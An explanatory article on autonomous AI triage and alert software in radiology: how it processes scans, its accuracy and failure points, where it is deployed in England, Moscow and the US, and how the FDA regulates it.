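# Autonomous AI triage and critical-finding alerts in radiology: use in health systems, oversight and reported failures

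## What does an AI triage system do with a scan?

In radiology, specially trained doctors called radiologists use images of the inside of the body to diagnose disease. In an emergency, the image is usually a computed tomography (CT) scan, in which an X-ray source circles the patient and a computer assembles cross-sections within seconds. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows many tissues in finer detail but takes longer. A radiologist reads each scan and writes a report for the doctor treating the patient. Scans wait in a queue called the worklist, where one that shows a stroke can be behind a dozen that show nothing urgent.

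Triage software is meant to shorten that wait. It analyses a scan before a radiologist opens it, marks the scan with a flag if it detects signs of an emergency, and moves the flagged scan up the worklist. Many products also send a message, called an alert, to a member of staff. The software looks for critical findings, which are results that need action within minutes or hours: bleeding inside the skull (intracranial haemorrhage, ICH), a clot in the lung arteries (pulmonary embolism, PE) or a blocked main brain artery (large vessel occlusion, LVO). *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (Weissflog, Keller and colleagues, 2025) counted 19 commercial products for ICH alone, with approvals dating back to 2018.

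The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls these products computer-aided triage and notification (CADt) software. Under the FDA's *Product Classification*, they pick out or prioritise time-sensitive scans for specified clinical users and give no other information from the image analysis, so they offer no diagnosis. Newer systems also write report text, using a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text about them.

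### One head CT, read in the ordinary way

A man arrives at an emergency department confused after a fall. A doctor suspects a bleed and orders a head CT. A technologist runs the scan, and the scanner produces several sets of images from it, called series. In the emergency service that *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026) describes, each head CT produced a series of 5 mm slices, a series of 0.5 mm slices and, when needed, images in other planes. All the images go to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores and displays scans. The technologist marks the exam as complete, and it joins the worklist.

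How long a scan waits in the queue depends on what else is there and how the department orders it. In the workflow without AI in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), radiologists read scans in the order they arrived, so urgent and routine scans waited about equally long. Elsewhere, the ordering doctor can mark a scan as urgent, but this helps less in an emergency department, where most scans are marked urgent. The queue also refills quickly. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025), a study by FDA staff and University of Chicago radiologists, found that the group that reads chest CTs received a new exam every 2.17 minutes on average in working hours and every 3.19 minutes outside them.

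When a radiologist opens the man's scan and sees blood, they usually phone the emergency doctor. The written report follows, often in two stages. In a teaching hospital, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) may sign a preliminary report, which the treating doctors can act on, before a staff radiologist signs the final one. The turnaround time is the time from the end of the scan to the report. Thompson and colleagues measure it to the first signature, whether it is the resident's or the staff radiologist's. In the meantime, the emergency doctor may have spotted a large bleed on the images unaided.

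### The same scan with the software running

The software adds a second path alongside this one. The new path has more steps than one might expect from the word "triage", and almost all of them can fail without any sign on the radiologist's screen.

Hospital systems first need a rule for selecting which exams to send to a given piece of AI software. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024) describes this routing in unusual detail at the University of Pennsylvania, though for a non-emergency tool that measures liver fat. When the technologist marked an exam complete, a message went to the image archive. The archive checked the exam's billing code against two codes for abdominal CT without contrast dye, dropped series that were only re-cuts of others, and had the rest sent to a cloud server. Other set-ups query the PACS on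 a timer. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that does so about every 60 seconds and then applies rules on scan type, site and care pathway.

A scan with the wrong code never reaches the server. Over 60 days at Penn, 3,178 scans were eligible by billing code, but 2,697 arrived. The team discovered that the other 481 were missing by searching the reporting database separately and comparing the totals. The completion mark can also be wrong. At Chicago, the hand-entered completion time was later than the report's time stamp in 5,327 of 16,579 exams, which cannot be right. A hospital that starts the analysis from such a mark may start it late. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists routing rules among the key documents to keep for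 each model, which makes it possible to trace a gap once somebody suspects one.

The software must then choose a series. At Penn it required cross-sections of even thickness within a set range, and it rejected 1,706 of the 2,697 scans for not meeting this requirement. In the cardiac deployment that Kadoury and colleagues report, 92 of 607 analyses failed, all because the exam contained no series of the right kind. Annalise Enterprise, a brain CT product from the Australian company Harrison-AI, uses a separate model to pick the series from the image data, according to its March 2026 FDA clearance file, which Innolitics reproduces.

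How a scan is taken and processed matters because the AI can give different results for the same head. *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection* (2025) describes 126 scans of a model head containing artificial aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), made with varying radiation dose and image processing. The AI reported 9 of the scans as negative.

The model computes a score from the chosen series. It is typically a convolutional neural network, a program that learns visual patterns from labelled examples. Harrison-AI, for example, trained Annalise on more than 200,000 brain CTs that radiologists had labelled. A high score means the images resemble the training scans that had the finding. Someone has to set a threshold, and the system flags any scan that scores above it.

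Annalise looks for infarcts (brain tissue dead from lack of blood) rather than bleeding. Its file gives results at several thresholds, which show the trade-off between missed infarcts and false flags. On thin-slice scans, the most permissive setting caught 89.2% of infarcts and left 84.1% of infarct-free scans unflagged, while the strictest caught 84.5% and left 93.1% unflagged. Per 1,000 scans with 100 infarcts, the strictest setting would miss about five more infarcts and raise about 80 fewer false flags. The right setting depends on how many false flags a department can handle before its staff stop reacting to them.

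The software usually outputs only a flag or no flag, so a scan that scored just below the threshold can look the same in the worklist as one that scored near zero or one that was never analysed. *Incidental pulmonary embolism in abdominal CT* (2024) reports that its investigators could not establish how many properly performed scans the AI had failed to analyse. In *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (2025), the software rejected 34 images and the evaluators could not find out why. A simple remedy is to show a reason in the scan's worklist row when a model did not run, as the platform of Kadoury and colleagues does. The American College of Radiology encourages manufacturers to show rejections and the reasons for them, but does not require it.

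At Penn, the analysis finished on all 991 scans that passed the checks, but only 784 results reached the PACS and the reporting system because network errors blocked the rest in batches. About a quarter of the 3,178 eligible scans therefore ended with a delivered result. Most of the loss came from deliberate technical exclusions, and an emergency product with looser criteria would presumably lose fewer scans, but a hospital that assumed the tool covered every eligible scan would have been badly wrong.

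If the result arrives, an icon appears beside the man's name on the worklist or his scan moves to the top, depending on the set-up. This helps only if it happens before a radiologist would have opened the scan anyway, and it usually can. Harrison-AI measured an average of 81.6 seconds in its own bench test, and Penn's average was 2.8 minutes, though one scan took 46.5 minutes.

Harrison-AI also states that Annalise never lowers a scan's existing priority. An unflagged scan keeps its priority label but waits longer when flagged scans move ahead of it, even if it shows a bleed that the software missed. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (2026) lists the handling of such cases among the open problems.

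Rapid ICH, one of the products for brain bleeding, can send clinicians an alert with a compressed preview image through the PACS, a workstation, email or a phone, according to a device summary from Innolitics. Radiologists who receive the alert must still view the full images. For the man with the head injury, the neurosurgeon on call could get a phone alert while his scan is still unread.

The last step is acknowledgement, a tap or reply that records that somebody has seen the alert. Without one, the only record is that a message went out. The on-call list may be out of date, the phone may be on silent, or three people may see the alert and each assume that another is dealing with it. The software's accuracy figures measure only how well it flags scans, so they would not reflect these failures. A hospital can guard against them with a rule that passes an unanswered alert to the next person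 after a set number of minutes.

### How often is a flag right?

Three measures describe that accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of scans with the finding that the software flags. Specificity is the share of scans without the finding that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged scans that have the finding, which a radiologist experiences as how often a flag is correct.

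Sensitivity and specificity are, at least to a first approximation, properties of the software. Positive predictive value depends as well on how common the finding is among the scans that the software analyses (its prevalence):

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, both within the published ranges that Weissflog and colleagues found for brain bleeding (68.2–99.7% and 83–97.7%). It analyzes two sets of 1,000 head CTs, one in which 100 patients have a bleed and one in which 10 do.

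| | 100 bleeds in 1,000 scans | 10 bleeds in 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 90 | 9 |
| Missed bleeds | 10 | 1 |
| False flags | 45 | about 50 |
| Flags that are right | 67% | about 15% |

The software is identical in both columns. In the first, two flags in three are correct. In the second, a radiologist who interrupts other work for each flag will find nothing about six times out of seven, because the 5% error rate applies to more healthy scans (990). An emergency department that scans mainly patients with severe symptoms may resemble the first column, and an outpatient clinic the second. A hospital therefore cannot work out from the maker's sensitivity and specificity alone what share of its own flags will be correct, and the product's performance in routine use has to be measured.

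In the first column, 10 of the 865 unflagged scans contain a bleed, or roughly 1 in 87. That risk is small for one patient but far too large for anyone to treat an unflagged scan as clear. The Annalise file includes a warning that the absence of a notification does not exclude an infarct.

The prevalence of PE also depends on which scans one counts. Thompson and colleagues found PE in 15.0% of the CT scans that doctors had ordered to look for it, but in only 0.319% of all the exams in the same radiologists' queue, most of which the software never analysed. The share of flags that are correct depends on the 15.0% rate, while the 0.319% rate matters for how much time a flag can save, because it covers all the exams that a flagged scan could move ahead of.

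### Five degrees of autonomy

Products that analyze the same kind of scan differ greatly in what they output and who can act on it. These differences can be grouped into five levels.

1. **A flag to the radiologist.** The software marks the scan or moves it up the worklist, and nobody outside radiology hears of it. Rapid SDH, which looks for bleeding between the brain and its outer lining, has indications for use on the website of the FDA that describe it as an aid to trained radiologists.

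2. **An alert to the treating team before a radiologist has read the scan.** NeuroICH sends a notification and a non-diagnostic image to a specialist's phone, according to the summary at Innolitics. In the maker's own comparison the notification took 0.37 minutes on average, against 18.3 in standard care; that is time to a message, not to treatment. Such products come with conditions. Clinicians whom JLK-ICH notifies must look at uncompressed images on a diagnostic viewer and talk to the treating clinician before they make decisions about care, as its entry at Innolitics sets out.

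3. **A draft report.** The software writes report text, which only the radiologist sees until he or she has edited and signed it. Kadoury and colleagues connected an open vision-language model, MedGemma 1.5, to their platform to draft chest X-ray reports, and added that this proves the connection works, not that the model is ready for patients.

4. **A preliminary report released before review.** Treating doctors can read the software's text and act on it, and a radiologist checks it afterwards. The software now stands where the resident stood in the ordinary workflow. The American College of Radiology tells practices to consider whether outputs go straight into the patient's record or only after review, and recommends against communicating or permanently storing them unless a qualified reader has worked them into the normal report.

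5. **Autonomous reporting.** The software issues a final report that no radiologist has reviewed. The nearest examples concern chest X-rays, where software can sort out the normal ones by itself; *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) notes that only a few countries have overcome the legal and practical barriers to this.

The degrees are ordered by how much of the radiologist's reporting work the software takes over. Risk does not rise quite as steadily. A draft report contains far more that could be wrong than an alert does, but it goes only to a person whose job is to check it. A second-degree alert contains almost no information, yet it can mobilize a surgical team before anyone qualified has read the scan.

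Other scales divide the range differently. The American Medical Association, which maintains the billing codes for US medical services, uses three classes in *CPT Appendix S*: assistive, augmentative and autonomous. It revised them in May 2026. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* (2025) has a table that runs from level 0, where the radiologist works alone, to level 4, where AI acts without any validation. Neither scale separates an alert to a surgeon from a flag in the radiologist's queue, the distinction that matters most in practice for triage software.

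By these definitions, only the fifth degree removes the radiologist, but even the first is autonomous in a fair sense. The software selects the man's head CT, scores it, and reorders the queue or sends the alert without anyone requesting the analysis or approving any of these steps beforehand. The radiologist who later reads the scan can overrule the flag, but cannot undo the delay for another patient whose bleed the software missed and who has waited forty minutes further down the list.

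Reading every scan is therefore not the same as overseeing the software. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses AI for bleeding on head CT as a worked example and separates the task from its oversight. The radiologist who reviews flags and interprets images is part of the task. Oversight belongs to a senior radiologist who audits decisions and a safety officer who watches for drift, a change in the software's performance over time. The distinction is not absolute, since the paper also counts a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report as a real-time overseer. But a radiologist working through a list sees one patient at a time. Only someone who looks at the whole list would notice a batch of results lost to a network error, or a scanner whose images the software has been rejecting since its last update.

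## Where are these systems in use?

By September 2026 the FDA had cleared more than 1,500 AI algorithms, most of them for medical imaging, according to Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026). For PE alone, Thompson and colleagues counted eight cleared triage products in 2025. These numbers count the products companies may sell. Before a product affects patients, a hospital has to sign a contract, its engineers have to connect the software to the scanners and the PACS, and staff have to start looking at the output. Announcements often don't distinguish these steps, and a company can include a hospital in its total at almost any of them.

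### England: every stroke centre, about half the patients

England has unusually good data on whether clinicians use AI software once it is installed. Since July 2021, its national stroke audit has had a field for whether clinicians used AI to interpret a patient's brain scan. In *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues (2025) used the audit to follow the rollout of Brainomix 360 Stroke, made by an Oxford company, at 26 hospitals. Six were comprehensive stroke centres, which can remove a clot from a brain artery through a catheter. The other 20 were primary stroke centres, which mostly have to transfer patients for that procedure and often have no specialist in brain imaging.

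The software processes plain head CT, CT angiography (which shows the arteries) and CT perfusion (which shows blood flow through brain tissue). It helps the stroke team judge how much tissue is affected and whether a large artery is blocked. The output informs decisions about treatment and transfer, so it is more like an alert to the treating team than a flag in the radiologist's queue.

None of the 26 hospitals used the software before March 2020, and all of them did from January 2022. From then until the end of 2023, clinicians used AI for 15,377 of the 28,670 stroke patients admitted (53.6%). Staff did not necessarily ignore the software for the rest. Some patients arrive too late for clot removal, so a stroke team may have no reason to open their results, and the analysis may have failed for others.

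Several authors, including the corresponding author, work for Brainomix. But the usage figure comes from the national audit, and investigators independent of the company ran the analyses.

Uptake was also fast at the other 81 hospitals in England that admit stroke patients, where the number using AI stroke software rose from 5 at the end of February 2020 to 56 at the end of February 2023. Digital Health's *All 107 stroke centres in England using AI technology, says NHSE* (2024) cites an NHS England official, Darrien Bold, as saying that all 107 used it by late 2024. More than 70 hospitals use Brainomix, according to NHS England's *‘Life-changing’ AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025), so the rest presumably use competing products. These later figures count hospitals, and the 53.6% is a reason not to read them as counts of patients.

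### Moscow: one service for 67 hospitals

Moscow's health department connected AI to the city's central imaging system. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that covers 67 inpatient organisations and 176 CT scanners. Celsus, NTechMed CT Brain and Third Opinion, all commercial products, check head CT scans for bleeding. Each developer had to apply to the programme and pass technical and clinical tests before its product could run on patients' scans.

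The service started in April 2022 and processed 67,704 scans that year, 144,896 in 2023 and 226,942 in 2024. A result takes at most six minutes and includes copies of the images with the suspected bleeding marked. Of the three, only Third Opinion is listed as moving critical cases up the queue, so much of this service is help with reading rather than triage in the strict sense.

The software processed 439,542 scans, but radiologists could disregard its results, so that total does not show how many reports it influenced. The count is also the programme's own, since the authors include staff of the health department's research centre.

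### The United States: large totals, fewer documented deployments

Aidoc, a New York company, sells individual triage products and a platform, aiOS, that runs them. In January 2026 it claimed adoption at more than 1,600 medical centres (Aidoc, 2026). By late May it claimed nearly 2,000 hospitals (Aidoc, 2026). A medical centre and a hospital may not be the same unit, so the difference is a poor measure of growth. A hospital that runs one pulmonary embolism tool also counts the same as one that runs a dozen products. Aidoc's competitor RapidAI has a platform in more than 2,500 hospitals, according to AZmed (2026), a French company that sells X-ray software through that platform. Some hospitals may well use both companies' products.

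Hospitals that have studied their own scans provide firmer evidence. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined two years of scans from Emory's 17 facilities in and around Atlanta, where two Aidoc products were running. One checks CT scans ordered to look for pulmonary embolism. The other checks routine chest and abdominal scans for clots that nobody suspected. After exclusions, the study covered 30,678 scans of the first kind and 37,191 of the second. Both products caught a smaller share of clots than in their FDA clearance tests. The researchers list no affiliation with Aidoc. They could not verify that Emory was running the same version that the FDA had reviewed.

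At Northwell Health, researchers compared Aidoc's PE software with radiologists' readings on 32,501 scans over 18 months, according to *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026). As in Moscow, this is the number of scans the software processed. A radiologist may have opened some of them before the flag arrived, or read them without noticing the flag.

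Alerts that bypass the radiology queue can involve far fewer patients. *Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Guided Pulmonary Embolism Response Team (AIPERT)* describes a hospital network in which software detects pulmonary embolism (PE) and strain on the right side of the heart, then alerts specialists who can arrange a transfer or a procedure. The study reports 147 transferred PE patients in the first two years with the software.

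Other health systems have announced deployments without publishing figures on use. Mercy (2025) began a phased rollout of Aidoc's platform in Fort Smith, Arkansas, and Oklahoma City in January 2025 and aims to cover most imaging at all its facilities. OSF HealthCare is expanding its use of RapidAI's platform from some sites to all 18 of its hospitals in Illinois and Michigan, according to Imaging Technology News' *OSF Healthcare, RapidAI Expand Enterprise AI Partnership* (2026).

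In August 2026, twelve health systems, including Mercy and Northwell, formed a consortium with Aidoc to design AI workflows and measure their effects. Together they care for nearly 20 million patients a year (Aidoc, 2026), but that figure covers all their patients, not just those whose scans the software analyses.

The same caution applies to SimonMed, a chain of more than 180 outpatient imaging centres in 10 states. On 1 December 2026 it announced that it would run triage software from a2z Radiology AI, a start-up, throughout its CT network. The software looks for 26 findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. It is already running on live scans, but SimonMed has not said at how many centres. The company's previous rollout suggests that reaching the rest could take a while. In 2022 it introduced a tool that prioritises X-rays with fractures, and it did not fully integrate the tool until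 2025, according to SimonMed (2026).

SimonMed gives the example of a patient whose routine scan for abdominal pain reveals a large aneurysm of the aorta, the body's main artery. A flag could save more time here than in an emergency department, because the scan isn't marked as urgent and might otherwise wait much longer. But dangerous findings are rarer among outpatients, so a larger share of the flags will be false.

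### Millions of drafts from a model without clearance

Radiology Partners, a US company whose network of more than 4,000 radiologists reads over 55 million scans a year, uses AI to draft reports. Its subsidiary Mosaic Clinical Technologies runs the vision-language models that write the drafts for these radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners launches new AI-based platform* describes how the drafting began with X-rays, under the supervision of an institutional review board, a committee that oversees research on people. The models were also drafting head CT reports by the time AuntMinnie published *Radiology Partners, Mosaic acquire Cognita Imaging*, about the purchase of the company that develops them. They now also draft reports on CT scans of the neck, chest, abdomen and pelvis.

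By 22 October 2026 the models had drafted nearly 8 million reports, about 1.7 million of them on CT scans, according to Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* (2026). That is almost four times as many CT scans as Moscow's service processed in 33 months. The FDA has not cleared the models, and Mosaic cannot sell them in the United States. Radiology Partners describes the work as trials toward FDA authorisation. The models draft more than 37,000 new reports a day, so a patient might find it hard to tell such a trial from routine use.

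Mosaic also publishes a larger figure for its dictation software, which organizes a radiologist's spoken findings and drafts the summary but does not interpret the scan. Radiologists now sign more than 100,000 reports a day in this software, or 75% of the daily total at Radiology Partners' clinical practices, according to Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports* (2026). If the practices produce roughly 133,000 reports a day, the models that interpret images draft a little over a quarter of them. All these figures come from the company that owns both the models and the practices.

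Europe, by contrast, has a certified product but no publicly named user. The drafting software a2z-Drafter is certified for sale in the European Union, and DeepHealth, a subsidiary of the US imaging company RadNet, has agreed to distribute it to radiology providers there, according to a2z Radiology AI (2026). Aidoc is also developing a drafting product, First Read. It is still investigational and is the subject of a study on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

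The deployments differ widely in how well their operators can document use:

| Deployment | Scans and findings | Start | What the software does | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 English hospitals | Head CT, CT angiography and perfusion; stroke | March 2020 to January 2022 | Supports the stroke team's decisions | 53.6% of patients; Nagaratnam and colleagues, from audit data |
| 67 Moscow organisations | Head CT; ICH | April 2022 | Marks images for the radiologist | 439,542 scans processed; Khoruzhaya and colleagues |
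| Emory, 17 facilities | Chest and abdominal CT; PE | Before the two-year study | Flags scans for the radiologist | 67,869 scans studied; Mansuri and colleagues |
| Mercy | Several scan types; ICH, PE, neck fractures, lung nodules and others | January 2025, two first sites | Flags scans for the radiologist | Announcement only; Mercy |
| SimonMed | Abdomen-pelvis CT; 26 findings | Announced December 2026 | Flags scans for the radiologist | Live at an unstated number of sites; SimonMed |
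| Radiology Partners | X-ray and CT; broad range of findings | 2025, X-rays first | Drafts the report | 1.7 million CT drafts; Mosaic Clinical Technologies |

### From one finding to many

Most triage products in hospitals today check for only one condition, and each product needs its own clearance, contract and connection to the hospital's systems. A hospital may need ten products to cover ten emergencies, and an emergency goes unflagged if nobody has built a product for it.

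Developers are now turning to foundation models, which learn from a large and varied collection of scans and then serve as the base for many detection tasks. Aidoc's abdominal CT product, cleared in January 2026, covers 14 findings in one workflow, 11 of them new. Aidoc plans to extend the approach to all CT and X-ray work within 18 months. a2z Radiology AI says its a2z-Drafter already covers 182 findings on CT of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis, and gives each a priority category that a worklist can use.

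In August 2026 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, approved an extra payment to hospitals for Aidoc's multi-finding product, according to Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026). The payment covers eligible inpatients in the traditional Medicare programme, so an outpatient chain would not receive it.

A longer list of findings also gives the software more chances to raise a false flag. Aidoc reports a mean specificity of 98% for its 11 new findings. In 1,000 scans that show none of the 11, the software would therefore raise an average of about 20 false flags per finding. About 220 scans would have a false flag if each flag fell on a different scan, about 200 if the errors were independent, and as few as 20 if the errors all fell on the same scans. The true figure depends on how the errors cluster, which cannot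 be determined from the mean specificity.

Aidoc claims roughly a tenfold reduction in false alerts compared with the best single-condition products. A department would need to check that claim against its total number of false alerts per shift, because those alerts interrupt its radiologists.

Reordering also helps less as more scans are flagged. A single flagged scan in a list of twenty goes to the front, but if eight are flagged, one of them may still have seven others ahead of it, and the twelve without flags wait longer than before.

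### Several tools, several meanings of "urgent"

Many hospitals will reach broad coverage by adding products one at a time. Imaging Technology News describes a radiologist who opens a chest CT and finds that one tool has put its result in the PACS, another has put a risk score in its own worklist, and a third needs a separate login. The results arrive at different times, and the tools use different definitions of urgent.

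Lior Eshel, who runs the software company TestDynamics, told the magazine that trouble starts when a hospital adds a second tool, because the gain is smaller while the hospital takes on another integration and another stream of alerts. Eshel has a commercial interest in this view because he sells a product that combines the outputs of such tools, but the problem is easy to see.

One tool may flag a small clot in an outer branch of a lung artery while another flags a large bleed in a different patient's brain. Neither tool has information about the other patient, so the worklist cannot rank the two scans unless the hospital has decided in advance which findings come first. Without such a rule, the small clot may go to the top because its result arrived a minute earlier.

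Platforms remove part of the burden by dealing with the separate logins and screens. RapidAI's platform carries more than 50 products, and AZmed says its X-ray results reach radiologists in the same viewer as their other AI results, while emergency and orthopaedic doctors see them in a mobile app. However, sharing a platform does not standardise what counts as a positive scan across products. Even a2z's 26 triage findings belong to three separately cleared devices, and the company states that each device's findings have their own definitions and performance testing. If a platform's connection to the PACS breaks, every tool that depends on it can stop at once.

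### Why MRI is almost absent

None of these deployments is reported to triage a specific MRI finding. Radiology Partners' models draft reports on X-rays and CT scans, a2z's products read CT, and Aidoc's 18-month plan mentions CT and X-ray. The software in the English study also processed CT. Some of the hospitals in that study also had limited access to MRI for patients with acute stroke, mainly at the comprehensive centres.

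One reason is that emergency patients usually have a CT first, so there would be fewer undiagnosed emergencies for an MRI triage tool to detect. It might be more useful for outpatients, whose scans can wait longer for a radiologist. For example, an MRI ordered for back pain may show unsuspected spinal cord compression, and the patient could lose the ability to walk while the scan waits in a routine queue.

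## What may a system do without a radiologist?

In the United States, a cleared triage product may analyse a scan, move it up the worklist and alert a doctor before any radiologist looks at it. It may not name a diagnosis, mark a suspected abnormality on the image or take a scan off the list, so a radiologist still has to read every scan. Europe has allowed one further step, in which software files the final report on X-rays that it classes as normal. No company is publicly known to have permission to do this with CT or MRI.

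These limits are part of a product's intended use, the purpose for which a regulator has allowed the company to sell it. The same neural network could be used to flag scans, draft reports or produce final reports. The company chooses which use to apply for, and the evidence it needs depends on that choice.

### The US triage class

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Elastic bandages are in class I and implanted pacemakers are in class III. Triage software is in class II, so it must meet special controls, which are requirements the FDA writes for a particular type of device.

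This type began with Viz.ai's ContaCT, which alerted stroke specialists to a suspected LVO. The FDA (2020) made its decision on ContaCT on 13 February 2018 and added the type to the federal rules two years later, as 21 CFR 892.2080. Under the regulation, which Innolitics reproduces, the software notifies a designated list of clinicians that a time-sensitive scan is ready for review. It does not mark or highlight a location on the original image, and it does not remove cases from the reading queue. It runs in parallel with the standard of care, which remains the default for every case.

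The ban on marking keeps triage software from steering where a radiologist looks. An arrow would usefully show where the suspected bleed is, but a radiologist who follows it may look less carefully elsewhere. The FDA has separate device types for software that locates or characterises a finding, and companies have to test those products differently. The Moscow service, which sends radiologists copies of the images with the suspected bleeding marked, would probably fall outside the triage type.

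The ban on removing cases matters most for autonomy. A product that removed normal head CTs from the reading list could save far more reading time than one that only reorders the list, but no company can sell such a product as triage software. Because triage software must run in parallel with the hospital's ordinary reading, that reading continues if the software fails.

Individual products have further limits. The FDA cleared the Annalise software for brain bleeding in April 2023. According to the product's file at Innolitics, the results are not meant to rule out a bleed or to be the sole basis for clinical decisions. The FDA made a similar point in a 2022 letter to clinicians about stroke software.

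The FDA tracks most products of this type under the code QAS. According to its entry for that code, FDA staff must assess the applications themselves because outside reviewers are not eligible. Manufacturers also cannot combine malfunctions into summary reports.

These rules bind the companies that sell the software. The FDA does not regulate how doctors practise, and a doctor may use a device beyond its intended use. If a hospital treated every unflagged head CT as if a radiologist had read it, any restraint would have to come from medical licensing, payment rules and malpractice law.

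### What a clearance file contains

Most triage products reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. For the Annalise bleeding software, the predicate was Infervision's InferRead CT Stroke.AI. The file lists two differences between them, the set of findings and the algorithm. Such differences are allowed because equivalence means the same kind of purpose and comparable performance, but the company has to address them with test data.

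The special controls, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, set out what to test. The list includes the algorithm's accuracy, with its statistical uncertainty and separate results for different lesions, disease stages and scanners. It also includes triage effectiveness, such as improved time to review.

The Annalise accuracy study used 1,485 thin-slice scans and 1,878 thicker-slice scans from five US hospital network sites. Two neuroradiologists decided whether each scan showed a bleed, and a third settled disagreements. At the same threshold, the software caught 91.4% of subdural and epidural bleeds (between the brain and the skull) on thin slices and 82.4% on thicker ones. The two sets contained different numbers of cases, so chance may explain part of the gap, but a hospital that sends only thicker slices should not expect the thin-slice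 figure.

Specificity for the same bleeds on thin slices was 86.7% (95% confidence interval 79.6% to 92.9%), so a department could see 7 to 20 false flags per 100 scans without such a bleed. About two thirds of the test scans showed a bleed, far more than in any emergency department, so the share of flags that were correct in the test is a poor guide to the share a hospital would see.

The evidence for triage effectiveness was weaker. The company ran 277 positive scans through the software on a test bench, with no radiologist involved, and measured how long it took to return a result. The 81.6-second figure comes from this test. The FDA evidently accepted a fast result as a sign that someone would open the scan sooner, although the file contains no measurement of when anyone did.

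Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed the public summaries of 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, about three quarters of them in radiology. Only 24.0% of the summaries gave a sensitivity and 22.0% a specificity. Six devices had data from a randomised trial, and three summaries reported patient outcomes. Many of the devices don't detect disease, and the FDA's reviewers see more than the public summary, but a hospital choosing a product usually has only that summary and whatever the company sends it.

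### Updates agreed in advance

Retraining a model may change how the product performs, and a significant change normally requires a new 510(k). In its original application, a company can include a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result the new version must reach. If the FDA clears the plan, the company can release those updates without another submission.

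A company that expects to add training scans from a new make of scanner could commit in its plan to test the new version of its product on a fixed set of scans and release it only if sensitivity has not fallen. The product has to stay within its intended use, so the company could not use a plan to change a product that flags scans into one that drafts reports.

The FDA has also made a change plan part of the definition of one device type. PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* describes an order, effective on 17 June 2026, that places machine-learning software for measuring images in class II if it comes with a change plan. The order does not cover triage software. The classification dates from February 2023, and later products of this kind can use the first product as their predicate.

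Under a change plan, a hospital's software can change while its clearance stays the same. The Emory researchers could not verify that their hospitals were running the version the FDA had reviewed, and hospitals will face this uncertainty more often with change plans. A hospital needs the version number and release date of each update to interpret its own performance data.

### Attempts to end the review

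The FDA can exempt a class II device type from 510(k) review if it decides the review is not needed for safety. One factor it considers is whether users would readily notice a harmful change in the device before it hurt anyone, and most of the argument about radiology software concerns this factor.

In January 2021 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, proposed exempting 83 class II device types from the 510(k) premarket notification requirement. They included AI software for triage, detection and diagnosis, according to the American College of Radiology's *HHS Rejects Former Secretary 510k Exemption Proposals*. Three months later, under a new administration, HHS and FDA (2021) withdrew the proposal and called the exemptions and the reasons for them flawed.

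Harrison.ai, the company behind Annalise, tried again with a petition to the FDA in October 2025. It would have let a company with one cleared triage product sell others of the same type without a new 510(k), provided the company monitored them after sale and met transparency and training requirements (FDA, 2025). A company with a cleared flag for brain bleeding could have added one for PE without the FDA reviewing the test results first. By law, the petition would have counted as granted if the FDA had not responded within 180 days.

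The FDA refused the 510(k) exemption on 1 April 2026. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the agency considered it against the public interest and outside its legal powers. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency argued that one clearance does not show that a company will develop its next product well, because each finding needs its own test scans, experts and way of establishing the truth. The agency also argued that users cannot be relied on to spot errors. For example, a radiologist looking at a screening mammogram often cannot tell a true positive from a false one without a biopsy.

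The FDA also disclosed that every product it had cleared under one detection or diagnosis code over several years had first been put on hold. The reasons in each case included problems with the performance testing or its results, and many of the companies had an earlier clearance. Harrison.ai draws the opposite lesson in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, arguing that if every application is put on hold, the requirements deserve a closer look. The statistic supports the FDA's narrow point, since experienced companies evidently still submitted incomplete applications. But all of these products were eventually cleared, so the statistic does not show how many unsafe products the review kept from patients, or whether a lighter review would have let any through.

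Harrison.ai also points out that companies sometimes remove findings from a product in response to FDA feedback, and that the agency does not systematically track these removals. If a company drops a finding because the study would be too expensive, no software will flag it. Harrison.ai gains from lighter rules, but its complaint is reasonable.

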